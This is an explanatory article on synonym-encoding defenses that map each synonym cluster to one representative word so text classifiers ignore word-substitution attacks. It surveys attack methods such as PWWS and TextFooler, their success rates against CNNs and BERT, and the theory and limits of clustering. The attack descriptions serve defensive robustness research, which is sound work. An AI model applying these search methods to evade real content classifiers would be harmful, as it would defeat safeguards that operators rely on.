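# Mapping synonyms to one representative word: a defense that makes text classifiers ignore synonym swaps

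## How one code per synonym cluster blocks synonym attacks

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed list of categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news story. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute with numbers, so the program first looks up each word in a table that holds a list of numbers, called a word vector, for every word in its vocabulary. Researchers build these tables from large collections of text so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use vectors of 300 numbers for several of their models. The network turns the sequence of vectors into a probability for each category, and the most probable category is the prediction.

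Synonyms such as "film" and "movie" have similar but not identical vectors, so they give the network slightly different inputs, and nothing in ordinary training forces the output to stay the same when one replaces the other. An attacker can exploit this by swapping words for synonyms until the prediction changes. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about an airline whose response to delayed flights was "thoughtful". A large language model will probably label the sentence positive, but replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" can change the label. The example is debatable because "polite" is fainter praise, and every method in this field faces the problem of deciding which words are really interchangeable.

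Attackers can also use typos or paraphrase whole sentences, but spelling correction can undo many typos, and paraphrases often change the meaning. Synonym swaps usually preserve grammar and meaning, so *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) still treats them as an unsolved weakness of text models, including large language models used as classifiers.

### How badly an undefended classifier does

A word's substitution set contains the word itself and every word the attacker may replace it with. Bouri and Saoud build each set from the word's nearest neighbors among the word vectors, taking at most eight within a fixed distance. With eight substitutes per word, a ten-word sentence has 9¹⁰ variants, about 3.5 billion, and a film review is usually much longer. Attackers can't try every variant, so they use search algorithms.

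One standard synonym attack is PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), from 2019. For each word in the text, PWWS looks up synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and picks the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct category. It also measures the word's saliency, which is how much deleting the word changes that confidence. It combines the drop in confidence and the saliency into a score, then swaps words one at a time, starting with the highest score.

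Bouri and Saoud trained an ordinary convolutional network (CNN), which scans text for short patterns of neighboring words, on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labeled positive or negative. The CNN classified 89.7% of the unaltered test reviews correctly. When they attacked 1,000 randomly sampled test reviews with PWWS, accuracy fell to 0.6%. Attacks using two other search algorithms reduced it to 2.6% and 1.4%.

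Other models also lost most of their accuracy. A recurrent network, which processes words in sequence, fell from 89.1% to 0.2% under PWWS. BERT, a much larger network first trained on general text, fell from 92.1% to 10.3% under an attack called TextFooler. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one behind the airline example, measured a drop from 88.7% to 4.4% for their own undefended CNN on IMDB under PWWS. Their paper, *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, introduced the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), the main example of the defense that follows.

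### The encoder, and why it works

The defense changes the text before the network gets it. The designer sorts the vocabulary into clusters of synonyms, so that each word belongs to exactly one cluster, and picks a representative for each cluster. A fixed function, the encoder, then replaces every word of every text with the representative of its cluster. Write π for the encoder, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for a text of n words, and g for the network that does the classifying. The complete classifier f is

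f(x) = g(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)).

Suppose that "film", "movie" and "picture" form one cluster, represented by "film". "Excellent", "superb" and "outstanding" form another, represented by "excellent", while "story" and "plot" are represented by "story", and "thin" is in a cluster by itself. Both "superb movie, thin plot" and "outstanding picture, thin story" then become "excellent film, thin story". The clusters allow 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 different texts that all become these same four words, so g cannot distinguish them.

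The general statement takes two lines to prove. Let x and x′ be two texts of n words each, and suppose that at every position i the two words have the same code, π(xᵢ) = π(x′ᵢ). Then the sequences (π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) and (π(x′₁), …, π(x′ₙ)) agree in every entry, so they are the same sequence. A function returns the same output for the same input, hence

f(x′) = g(π(x′₁), …, π(x′ₙ)) = g(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) = f(x).

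This property, called in-cluster invariance, means that replacing words with others from the same cluster leaves the prediction unchanged. It holds however many words the attacker swaps, even if the attacker has the full source code and weights of g, because all words in a cluster are mapped to the same code before the text reaches g.

The proof uses no property of g, so it holds for a network of any size, whether it is a CNN, BERT or a lookup table, well or badly trained, smooth or erratic. Other methods of proving robustness mostly depend on the network's internal structure and become harder to apply as networks grow. Interval bound propagation, for example, computes ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer.

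The proof depends on assumptions that are easy to break by accident. The encoder must code each word independently of its neighbors. Otherwise, a swap at position 3 could change the code at position 5, and the two code sequences would no longer match. The network must receive only these codes, with no extra input computed from the original text, such as a character count. The encoder also needs a rule for strings outside the vocabulary, since an attacker can type anything. Finally, the two texts must line up word for word, so the proof does not cover inserting or deleting a word, or replacing a word with a phrase.

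### What does not follow

In-cluster invariance guarantees that the prediction stays the same when words are swapped within a cluster, but not that the prediction is correct. If g mislabels the encoded text "excellent film, thin story", then f mislabels all 18 texts that share that encoding, and the attacker doesn't need to change anything. The proof also holds for any clustering, including one that groups words with different meanings. If "thoughtful" and "polite" share a cluster, the classifier cannot distinguish warm praise from faint praise, even in a review whose correct label depends on the difference. If "good" and "bad" share a cluster, which can happen because word vectors sometimes place antonyms close together, swapping them reverses the meaning but leaves the prediction unchanged.

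The proof also gives no guarantee for swaps between words in different clusters. Suppose the attacker may replace "polite" with either "courteous" or "thoughtful", and the designer put only "courteous" in the same cluster as "polite". Swapping in "courteous" is harmless. Swapping in "thoughtful" is a cross-cluster substitution, which changes the code that g receives, so the prediction may change. "Polite" is therefore a boundary word, a word with at least one allowed substitute in another cluster. The proof covers every substitution the attacker may make in a text only if the text contains no boundary words.

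Putting the entire vocabulary into one cluster eliminates boundary words, so no synonym swap can change the classifier's prediction. But every text of n words then becomes the same symbol repeated n times, and the classifier is useless because it can respond only to the text's length. If each word instead has its own cluster, the encoder leaves every text unchanged and f is identical to g. The theorem then guarantees only that a text gets the same prediction as itself, and the classifier is the undefended CNN, which scored 0.6%.

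A useful clustering has to balance two properties, which *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) calls stability and fidelity. Stability means that the variants of an input share few encodings, and fidelity means that the encodings keep enough information for the task. How much information is enough depends on the task. In the paper's toy example, 2 and 6 can share a code if the task is to say whether a number is even, but not if the task is to give the remainder after division by 3, because the remainders are 2 and 0. Similarly, a cluster that does no harm when sorting news by topic could ruin a sentiment classifier.

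### Where the idea came from

Defenses merged similar inputs to limit an attacker's choices before the idea was applied to synonyms. One defense for image classifiers rounds colors to a coarser scale. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) adapted this idea to sequences in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* and called their method sequence squeezing. They worked on malware, where the "words" are the system functions that a program calls. Their algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest vectors, then replaces each group with one of its members. For example, malware authors can substitute HttpSendRequestW for the more suspicious HttpSendRequestA, and squeezing turns it back into HttpSendRequestA. The researchers did not retrain the original classifier. They mainly used squeezing to detect attacks, flagging an input if the classifier's confidence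 differed sharply between the original and squeezed versions. They left tests on natural language to future work.

The immediate forerunner for text dealt with spelling. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) placed a word recognizer in front of the classifier. The recognizer is a small neural network that takes a possibly misspelled sentence and outputs its best guess at the intended words. One well-chosen character edit per sentence cut the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the recognizer brought it back to 75%. The paper's more lasting contribution was the finding that a recognizer with fewer spelling errors did not always make the classifier more robust. Robustness also depended on sensitivity, defined as the number of distinct outputs an attacker can induce divided by the number of altered inputs.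 Classifiers that work on whole words already have low sensitivity, because most misspellings are outside their vocabulary and are mapped to a single "unknown" symbol.

A synonym encoder reduces that count to one for swaps within a cluster. The recognizer cannot guarantee a count of one because it predicts each word from the whole sentence. A typo in one word can therefore change its prediction for another, and checking every combination of typos is infeasible.

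Jones and colleagues replaced the recognizer with a fixed word-by-word encoder in a framework called RobEn. They pointed out that the variants of an input collapse into few encodings, so one can check them all. They built and tested RobEn only against typos, and although they wrote that the framework "extends easily" to synonym swaps, they did not run that experiment.

SEM had already applied the same design to synonyms in 2019, with a conference version in 2021. Its algorithm clusters words with nearby vectors and gives each cluster the code of a common word. The encoder sits in front of an otherwise unmodified network, which is trained as usual. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) credits SEM's encoder with identifying synonym attacks, which is misleading because the encoder rewrites every text using the same table, without checking for tampering.

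Wang and colleagues presented SEM as an empirical defense and supported it by running three attack algorithms against it. They contrasted it with certified defenses, which they described as offering a provable guarantee but requiring heavy computation and lowering accuracy on ordinary text. They did not state in-cluster invariance as a theorem, though it follows from their design. Their stated goal was an encoder E with E(x′) = x for every text x′ in the neighborhood of x. No encoder can meet this goal for all texts at once. Every text lies in its own neighborhood, so if x and x′ are different texts and x′ is a neighbor of x, E(x′) would have to equal both x and x′. The achievable goal is E(x′) = E(x), which SEM meets exactly for those neighbors whose words it has put in the same clusters.

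### Four accuracy figures and their order

Papers on this subject use similar names for several different quantities, and confusing them makes a defense look much stronger than it is. Let B(x) be the set of all texts, including x itself, that the attacker can make from x by allowed substitutions.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every allowed substitution. A text x with true label y counts as correct only if f(x′) = y for all x′ in B(x), so one misclassified variant among billions makes the text count as an error. Ideally, one would report robust accuracy, but for most networks nobody can compute it.

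Researchers therefore approach it from two sides. Accuracy under attack is the accuracy that remains after a particular search algorithm has looked for a harmful change. The algorithm may miss one, so the figure is at best an upper limit on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which someone has proved that the prediction is correct under every allowed substitution. The proof may fail on a text that is in fact safe, so certified accuracy is a lower limit. In order:

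certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

The middle inequality requires the attack to stay inside B(x). If the allowed swaps come from word vectors but the attack draws its synonyms from WordNet, the attack may leave B(x), and its result then gives no bound. The last inequality relies on the usual convention that an attack doesn't change texts the classifier already gets wrong.

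The upper limit that an attack sets on a model's robust accuracy can be loose. In the SEM experiments on IMDB, PWWS and a genetic algorithm each left the undefended BERT model with 40.7% accuracy, while a simple greedy search left it with 24.5%. Wang and colleagues took the synonyms from the same word vectors for all three attacks. PWWS alone would have put the limit some 16 points too high, and a better search might lower it further.

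An encoder can make it possible to compute robust accuracy directly. Jones and colleagues did this for typos, not synonyms, by combining their better clustering with BERT. Averaged over six language tasks, clean accuracy was 76.1%, accuracy under a search attack was 73.4%, and robust accuracy was 71.3%. They computed robust accuracy by running g on every encoding that typos could produce, counting the very few inputs with more than 10,000 such encodings as errors. The 2.1-point gap between accuracy under attack and robust accuracy comes from inputs for which a harmful set of typos exists but the search did not find it.

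If every substitution set lay inside a single cluster, no such check would be needed. All texts in B(x) would have the same encoding, so f would be constant on B(x) and robust accuracy would equal clean accuracy. The defense's only drawback would then be lower clean accuracy.

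## Deciding which words count as synonyms

The synonym relation is the rule that determines which pairs of words count as interchangeable. Whether every substitution set lies inside one cluster depends on this rule, as do robust accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. If the synonym list for "film" contains only "movie" and "picture", a proof that a review is safe covers replacing "film" with either of those words but not with "flick".

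The choice of synonym list can greatly change the results. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) attacked a BERT sentiment classifier on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using the same greedy search each time and varying only the source of the synonyms. The attack succeeded on 56.2% of the sentences with synonyms from word vectors, 64.6% with synonyms from WordNet, and 74.8% with synonyms from a dictionary called HowNet.

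A longer list covers more of the real synonyms an attacker could use, but a list that is too long also includes words that change the meaning, and the classifier would wrongly ignore those swaps.

### Nearest neighbors in counter-fitted vectors

Wang and colleagues took SEM's synonyms from word vectors. They write Syn(w, δ, k) for the k words nearest to w, counting only words closer than δ:

Syn(w, δ, k) = {ŵ₁, …, ŵₖ}, where ‖w − ŵ₁‖ ≤ … ≤ ‖w − ŵₖ‖ < δ.

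Here ‖w − ŵ‖ is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the vectors of the two words. If fewer than k words lie within δ, the list contains only those words. Wang and colleagues chose k = 10 and δ = 0.5 after comparing accuracy on IMDB across a range of values. Smaller values left some close synonyms with different codes, and larger ones included words that were not close synonyms.

They altered GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, because it often places antonyms close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest GloVe neighbors of "east" as "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast". The five nearest to "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić and colleagues were building dialogue systems for tasks such as finding restaurants, where confusing cheap with expensive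 is a serious error.

Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts finished vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Let d(u, v) = 1 − cos(u, v), which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Write d for the distance between two words before the adjustment and d′ for the distance after it. The procedure moves the vectors to make this total as small as possible:

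The word vectors are adjusted to minimize Σ over antonym pairs of max(0, 1 − d′) + Σ over synonym pairs of d′ + Σ over old neighbors of max(0, d′ − d), where d and d′ are the distances between two words before and after the adjustment. The first term penalizes antonyms that are less than 1 apart, the second penalizes distance between synonyms, and the third penalizes moving words farther apart if they were originally neighbors.

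An antonym pair at distance 0.3 adds 0.7 to the total, but it adds nothing once the two vectors are at right angles. A synonym pair at distance 0.3 adds 0.3, so the procedure pulls the words together. The last sum penalizes pairs of words that were close in the original space and have drifted apart, which keeps most of what the vectors had captured from text. The procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

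After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbors of "east" are "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". The nearest neighbors of "expensive" no longer include "cheaper" or "inexpensive". On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity, counter-fitting raised the rank correlation between the GloVe distances and the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58. The average human annotator reaches 0.78.

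Some of the remaining errors come from the method. Mrkšić and colleagues had 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, fewer than one pair per word. Where the lists contain nothing about two words, the last sum tends to keep them as close as they were. The new neighbors of "British" include "London" and "BBC", and those of "expensive" include "afford". With different starting vectors, counter-fitting separated "sunset" from "sunrise" but did not correct "dinner" and "breakfast" or "groom" and "bride".

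### Dictionaries and language models as sources

PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which groups them into sets, one for each sense of a word. PWWS merges the sets for all of a word's senses into one list. WordNet is still a common choice, and *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) draws its replacements from it. People compiled the sets by hand, so they don't contain antonyms, but the lists are short and many words have no synonyms listed.

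HowNet describes the senses of over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. Zang and colleagues allowed a swap if both words were the same part of speech and one sense of the first had the same sememes as one sense of the second. This gave 11 to 14 substitutes per word on average across three datasets, compared with 3 to 4 from WordNet or from word vectors with a language-model filter. They searched among these substitutes with particle swarm optimization (PSO), in which many candidate texts move toward the best ones found so far.

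A masked language model, such as BERT, is a network trained to guess hidden words from the words around them. An attacker can hide a word and use the model's top guesses as substitutes, as BERT-Attack and CLARE do. Another attack, BAE, leaves the word visible, which is meant to keep the guesses closer to the original meaning. Neither method uses a fixed list of substitutes, since the guesses depend on the sentence.

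The table compares real lists of substitutes for two words. "Pie" comes from a film review in which a woman "breaks the pie dish", an example from Zang and colleagues. "Private" comes from a news headline about a private team preparing a human spaceflight. Chiang and Lee (2022) print up to 30 substitutes for "private" from each source in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*

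| Word | Source | Substitutes (a selection for "private") |
|---|---|---|
| pie | Word vectors with a language-model filter | tart, pizza, apple, shoemaker, cake, cheesecake |
| pie | WordNet | none |
| pie | HowNet | cheese, popcorn, ham, cream, cake, pizza, chocolate and 56 more |
| private | Counter-fitted vectors | personal, confidential, secret, undercover, soldier, deprived, camera |
| private | BERT, word hidden | google, my, chapter, ukrainian, baltimore, donald |
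| private | BERT, word visible | personal, official, local, billionaire, independent, public |

Zang and colleagues consider many of the food words from HowNet appropriate substitutes. They may be for a sentiment classifier, because "ham" is no more positive or negative than "pie". But they are poor synonyms, and a classifier that sorts recipes would need to tell ham from chocolate. BERT also suggests words that aren't synonyms. When the original word is hidden, it suggests whatever fits the gap. Even when the word is visible, it suggests "public" for "private".

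### Where the lists depart from synonymy

Limiting each word's list to k synonyms can make synonymy one-way, although the cutoff δ alone would be symmetric because distance is the same in both directions. As an invented example, let k = 2 and place four words on a line, with "sublime" at 0, "excellent" at 0.20, "superb" at 0.25 and "great" at 0.30. The two nearest words to "sublime" are "excellent" and "superb", but the two nearest to "excellent" are "superb" and "great". The attacker may therefore turn "sublime" into "excellent" but not the reverse. If the encoder gives these two words different codes, the pair makes "sublime" a boundary word but does not make "excellent" one. Checking a text therefore requires the list of each word that appears in it.

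Words with several senses cause a different problem. Chiang and Lee give the example of "recommend", which WordNet lists with "commend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and with "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pushing for something. "Commend" and "urge" are both synonyms of "recommend" but not of each other. Synonymy is therefore not transitive, but sharing a cluster is, so if "commend" and "urge" are both in the same cluster as "recommend", they are also in the same cluster as each other.

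PWWS does not restrict synonyms to the sense a word has in the text. In one of its attacks, the headline "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". Each replacement is a synonym of the original word in some sense, but not the one used in the headline. Synonym lists built from word vectors also mix senses. The counter-fitted neighbors of "sets", from the same spaceflight headline, include "defines", "matches", "gambling" and "toys".

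Words with nearby vectors can also differ in sentiment or strength. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let each word be replaced by any of up to eight neighbors from counter-fitted vectors, and printed some of the altered film reviews that fooled their classifiers. Many of the swaps are harmless, such as "film" to "cinema" or "best" to "finest". But "the worst movie" became "the toughest movie", a "really bad" Christmas movie became "really wicked", and a sequel "marred" by its songs became one "tempered" by them. "Talented" became "genius", much stronger praise. Counter-fitting pushes apart only the antonym pairs in its lists and any words that move with them, and "worst" and "toughest" are not antonyms, even though they are not synonyms in a film review.

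### Checking each swap against the sentence

Many of these bad swaps look wrong as soon as one reads them in context, so Jia and colleagues added an automatic check, adapted from a genetic attack published in 2018. A word w′ may replace the word at position i only if it is on the neighbor list of that word and also satisfies

log P(passage with w′) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5.

The passage is the word and the six words on either side of it, and P is the probability that a language model gives to the passage. The allowed set is now S(x, i), which depends on the whole text x and the position i, not just on the word. In principle, this check could accept "commend" and reject "urge" in "I highly recommend it", and do the opposite in a sentence about a travel agent who recommends staying at home.

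The 2018 attack swapped words one at a time and applied its check to the already altered text. Changing one word could therefore allow or forbid changes to its neighbors, and the attacker could replace the same word several times and drift far from its meaning. This made it hard to specify what the attacker could do. Jia and colleagues instead computed the allowed replacements for each word from the original text and let the attacker replace each word only once. This gives a definite set B(x) of allowed variants, without which robust accuracy has no clear meaning.

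The check is lenient. If the logarithms are natural, a margin of 5 allows a swap that makes the passage up to about 148 times less probable. All the film-review swaps quoted above passed, and so did one that changed "how the did it" (which already had a typo) to "how the am it".

A synonym encoder cannot use a check of this kind because its code π(w) depends only on the word w, so "recommend" gets the same code in every sentence. For the encoder to ignore every allowed swap, a word's cluster must contain every word that the check would accept in at least one sentence, which may be the entire neighbor list. The encoder then also merges words in sentences where the check would have kept them apart. If the designer merges fewer words, some sentences will allow swaps between clusters.

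An encoder that read the sentence could give each sense of a word its own code, but this would break the proof, which requires codes that do not depend on the neighboring words. Substitutes from a masked language model cause the same problem because they also depend on the sentence. Interval bound propagation avoids this problem because it starts from the set of words allowed at each position, and that set can differ between sentences.

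An attacker cannot replace a word that has no neighbors on the list. In the 50,000-word vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used for IMDB, 24,389 words had no neighbors, and words outside the vocabulary had none by definition. A classifier could score well on robustness by relying on such words, for instance unusual names. Jia and colleagues considered this a valid way to get a high certified accuracy but not a valid robustness strategy in general, and they deleted words outside the vocabulary before classification.

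### How many of the swaps are synonyms

Chiang and Lee sorted the word swaps that published attacks make, using a public collection of successful attacks on classifiers and no human judges. Their main analysis concerns BERT trained on AG News, a dataset of news stories in four topics. For each replaced word, a program guessed which WordNet sense the word had in its sentence. They counted a replacement as valid only if WordNet lists it as a synonym in that sense. The other categories were synonyms in a different sense, other forms of the same word (such as "market" and "marketed"), antonyms, and everything else.

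PWWS succeeded on 57.25% of the stories it attacked and swapped 26,600 words in doing so. About three quarters of the swaps used a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. The main text reports 75.4%, with another 20.2% using a synonym for the right sense. An appendix reports 73.2% and 16.2% for what appears to be the same set of swaps, and the paper does not explain the difference. The next table gives the appendix figures for PWWS and three other attacks on the same BERT classifier.

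| Attack | Source of substitutes | Right sense | Wrong sense | Form of the same word | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet | 16.2% | 73.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors, 50 nearest | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 90.9% |
| BAE | BERT, word visible | 0.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 89.4% |
| TextFooler-Adj | As TextFooler, with stricter filters | 4.3% | 9.6% | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Most attacks filter their candidates, but Chiang and Lee found that the usual filters work badly. They measured how well a cutoff on word-vector similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The cutoff scored 0.98 against antonyms, as expected after counter-fitting, but only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms. It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, because a form such as "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than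 any true synonym is. A stricter cutoff therefore leaves mainly other forms of the same word, which explains why they make up so much of TextFooler-Adj's swaps.

Filters that compare whole sentences did no better. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words of a story with random common words, the similarity score stayed above roughly 0.80, and many attacks set their cutoff at about 0.85 or lower. Antonym swaps scored about as high as synonym swaps.

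These percentages probably overstate the problem. WordNet has no synonyms for "pie", so by this standard even "tart" would count as unrelated. In one TextFooler attack, "stricken parent firm" became "bereaved parenting corporations". Chiang and Lee cite every swap there as an unrelated word, but "corporation" is a reasonable replacement for "firm". The program that predicts a word's sense also makes mistakes, and some of WordNet's senses are so similar that a synonym from the wrong one still fits.

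Human judgments are less severe, but they measure whether a sentence keeps its sentiment, which it can do even if many of the substituted words are poor synonyms. Zang and colleagues asked people to label 200 altered film-review sentences from each attack as positive or negative. Depending on the attack, between 65.5% and 74.5% of the altered sentences kept their original label, against 90.0% of unaltered sentences. The differences between the three synonym sources were not statistically significant. When Zang and colleagues loosened the filters on the word-vector attack so that it succeeded more often, the share of sentences that kept their label fell below 60%.

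### Clusters built from the same lists

Wrongly treating two words as synonyms does more damage in a defense than in an attack. An attack that makes this mistake produces one bad example, which a reader can discard, but an encoder that makes it removes the distinction between the two words from every text the classifier processes, even when no one is attacking.

SEM uses the same kind of vectors as TextFooler, but the 90.9% figure does not apply to it, because SEM takes only the ten nearest words and uses a much tighter cutoff. Wang and colleagues do not report what their lists contain, but Chiang and Lee's counts allow a rough estimate. For the words that TextFooler attacked, the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbors included on average 0.22 right-sense synonyms, 1.01 wrong-sense synonyms and 1.55 other forms of the same word. The ten nearest are among those 30, so for words like these SEM's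 lists contain on average at most 1.23 WordNet synonyms of either kind. The cutoff of 0.5 must shorten many of the lists and may remove most of the unrelated words.

TextFooler-Adj is probably a better guide to SEM's lists because its threshold is similar. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and SEM's distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875 for vectors of length one. If SEM's lists resemble TextFooler-Adj's swaps, a large share of their entries are other forms of the same word. Chiang and Lee count these as invalid because they usually make a sentence ungrammatical. This matters little for an encoder, because giving "market" and "markets" the same code loses very little that a topic or sentiment classifier needs. Most of the risk comes from the remaining words, and a tighter δ does not reliably remove the wrong-sense synonyms among them.

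Building the clusters from WordNet would avoid most of the unrelated words, but judging by PWWS's figures, wrong-sense synonyms would then probably be the main problem. Choosing the right sense requires looking at the rest of the sentence, which a fixed encoder cannot do. The designer could restrict each word to its most common sense, but an attacker who used another sense could then make more substitutions that cross clusters. An attacker who takes synonyms from a different source than the designer will also find such substitutions.

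Wang and colleagues considered the objection that words in a cluster are not synonyms in every context. To answer it, they replaced a random 10% of the words in AG News test stories with arbitrary dictionary words, and an ordinary CNN lost only 2.4% accuracy. This is weak evidence because a news story contains many clues to its topic, and replacing one word in ten at random rarely removes them all, whereas the sentiment of a short review can depend on one adjective. The test also used a CNN without an encoder, and an encoder changes a word everywhere it occurs, in training as well as in testing. Training a classifier on the encoded text and comparing its clean accuracy with that of an ordinary one would better measure how much merging hurts accuracy.

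## Grouping the synonyms into clusters

A synonym list gives the words that may replace one particular word. An encoder needs the whole vocabulary divided into clusters, with each word in exactly one. Synonym lists do not provide this division because the lists of two synonyms usually overlap but are not identical.

Sharing a cluster is an equivalence relation, so it is transitive. Synonymy is not transitive, as "commend", "recommend" and "urge" showed, so in general no clustering can reproduce it exactly. The designer has to merge some words that are not synonyms, which lowers accuracy, or separate some that are, which leaves some synonym swaps outside the guarantee.

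A chain of four words is enough to show the problem. Suppose a is a synonym of b, b of c, and c of d, with no other synonym pairs. Suppose also that a makes up 40% of the words in the text, b 20%, c 10% and d 30%. "Good", "sound", "heavy" and "big" form such a chain in WordNet, but the percentages are only illustrative.

### What it takes to cover every swap

The words form a graph, with a point for each word and a line between two words if the attacker may replace at least one of them with the other. A connected component of this graph is a word together with all the words reachable from it by following lines. The four words form a single component.

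The guarantee covers every allowed swap if and only if each component lies inside one cluster. The "if" direction holds because a line joins the two words of any allowed swap, so they belong to the same component. If that component lies inside one cluster, the two words have the same code, and in-cluster invariance applies.

For the other direction, suppose that the guarantee covers every allowed swap, so that π(u) = π(v) whenever a line joins u and v. Take any two words u and v in the same component and follow a path between them, u = w₀, w₁, …, wₘ = v. Each step gives an equation, and together they give

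π(u) = π(w₀) = π(w₁) = … = π(wₘ) = π(v).

So u and v are in the same cluster. In the example, π(a) = π(b) = π(c) = π(d), so a and d share a code even though they are not synonyms.

A one-way swap has the same effect as a two-way swap, because the equation π(u) = π(v) is symmetric. The words a and d must share a code even if the attacker can replace each word only once and so can never turn a into d. This is because the encoder uses the same codes for every text, and it has to protect texts containing a, texts containing b and texts containing c.

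Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind SEM, arrived at the same condition for computer programs in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*. Their classifiers identify who wrote a program. An attacker can disguise the author by rewriting the code without changing what it does, for example by turning a for-loop into a while-loop. The defense converts every program to a standard form before training and classification, much as a synonym encoder does with words. They draw a line between two programs if a single rewriting turns one into the other. A classifier resists the attacker throughout a component exactly when it gives every program in it the same label.

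This condition concerns labels, so it also applies to classifiers without an encoder. Any classifier that ignores every allowed swap in every text must give the same label to two texts that a chain of swaps connects. The best accuracy such a classifier can reach is

Σ over components C of max over labels y of P(the text is in C and has label y),

because the classifier must choose one label per component, and the most common label is the best choice. Adding a pair to the synonym relation can never raise this figure. If the pair joins two components whose most common labels differ, the figure falls.

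Suppose that every text is a single word, that 60% of texts are positive, and that a and b appear only in positive texts and c and d only in negative ones. If the synonym pairs are a–b, b–c and c–d, the four words form one component. A classifier that ignores every swap must give them all the same answer, so it does best by always answering "positive", which is right 60% of the time. Without the doubtful pair b–c, there would be two components, and the classifier could be right every time. In this extreme case, that one pair lowers the best possible accuracy by 40 percentage points. The loss is usually smaller for longer texts, because other words also help indicate the label.

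Covering every swap does not always give the highest robust accuracy. With b–c still an allowed swap, a and b can form a cluster labeled positive, and c and d a cluster labeled negative. An attacker who may swap each word once cannot turn a or d into a word from the other cluster, so the classifier is right on those texts even under attack. It fails on b and c, because the attacker can swap one for the other. Robust accuracy is 70%, compared with 60% for the single cluster. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues describe a similar case with one-way rewritings, in which the best classifier fails on a rare input that can turn into two common inputs with different labels.

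The comparison reverses if the attacker can swap the same word repeatedly. The attacker can then move every text into the wrong cluster, so robust accuracy falls to 0%, while the single cluster still gets 60%. Whether to cut a chain therefore depends on whether the attacker may replace a word more than once, which Jia and colleagues prohibited.

### How large the components are

Jia and colleagues considered giving each component one code and found that this would lose significant information. With their lists of up to eight neighbors, one component contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". An attacker could not replace the 24,389 words without neighbors, and that component held about three quarters of the rest. With one code per component, a sentiment classifier would therefore receive the same input for "an excellent film" and "a terrible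 film".

The problem can arise even without errors from word vectors. In *Using WordNet to Measure Semantic Orientations of Adjectives*, Kamps, Marx and colleagues built the same kind of graph from the hand-compiled WordNet, joining two words if they shared a synonym set.

| Part of speech | Words in largest component | Share of all such words | Words in second-largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
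| Nouns | 10,922 | 10% | 52 |
| Verbs | 6,365 | 57% | 14 |
| Adjectives | 5,427 | 25% | 30 |

Adverbs were an exception, with two largest components of only 64 and 61 words. The other parts of speech each have one enormous component and no medium-sized ones. Kamps and colleagues relate this to random graph theory. In a simple random graph, a giant component appears once points have more than one line each on average, and the remaining components stay small. Synonym graphs are not random, but lists of eight or ten words put many of them far above that threshold. A designer who wants medium-sized clusters is therefore unlikely to get them just by adjusting the lists and taking components.

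The largest adjective component contains "good" and "bad", "strong" and "weak", and "active" and "passive". Only four steps separate "good" from "bad": good, sound, heavy, big, bad. Each step is reasonable in some phrase. Good teeth are sound teeth, sound sleep is heavy sleep, a heavy spender is a big spender, and a bad headache can be a big one. The meaning changes because each middle word shares one sense with the word before it and a different sense with the word after it. If every word had only one sense, each component would be a single WordNet synonym set, in which all the words are synonyms of one another, and clustering would be easy. Words with several senses join these sets together.

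Synonym chains like these are an old word puzzle. Eckler (1988), in *Websterian Synonym Chains*, discusses one that Dmitri Borgmann published in 1967, which leads from "black" to "white" through "dark", "obscure", "hidden", "concealed", "snug", "comfortable", "easy", "simple" and "pure". Eckler could confirm it only by combining two editions of Merriam-Webster's dictionary, because neither contained every link. An attacker who combines several synonym sources, or a designer who does so to be safe, also gets more links and therefore larger components.

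Chains can also drift gradually, without any word changing its sense. For vectors of length one, SEM's distance limit of 0.5 allows an angle of just under 29 degrees between two synonyms, so four steps can add up to almost 116 degrees. Counter-fitting stops pushing antonyms apart once they are at a right angle, so a short chain of close neighbors could still connect them.

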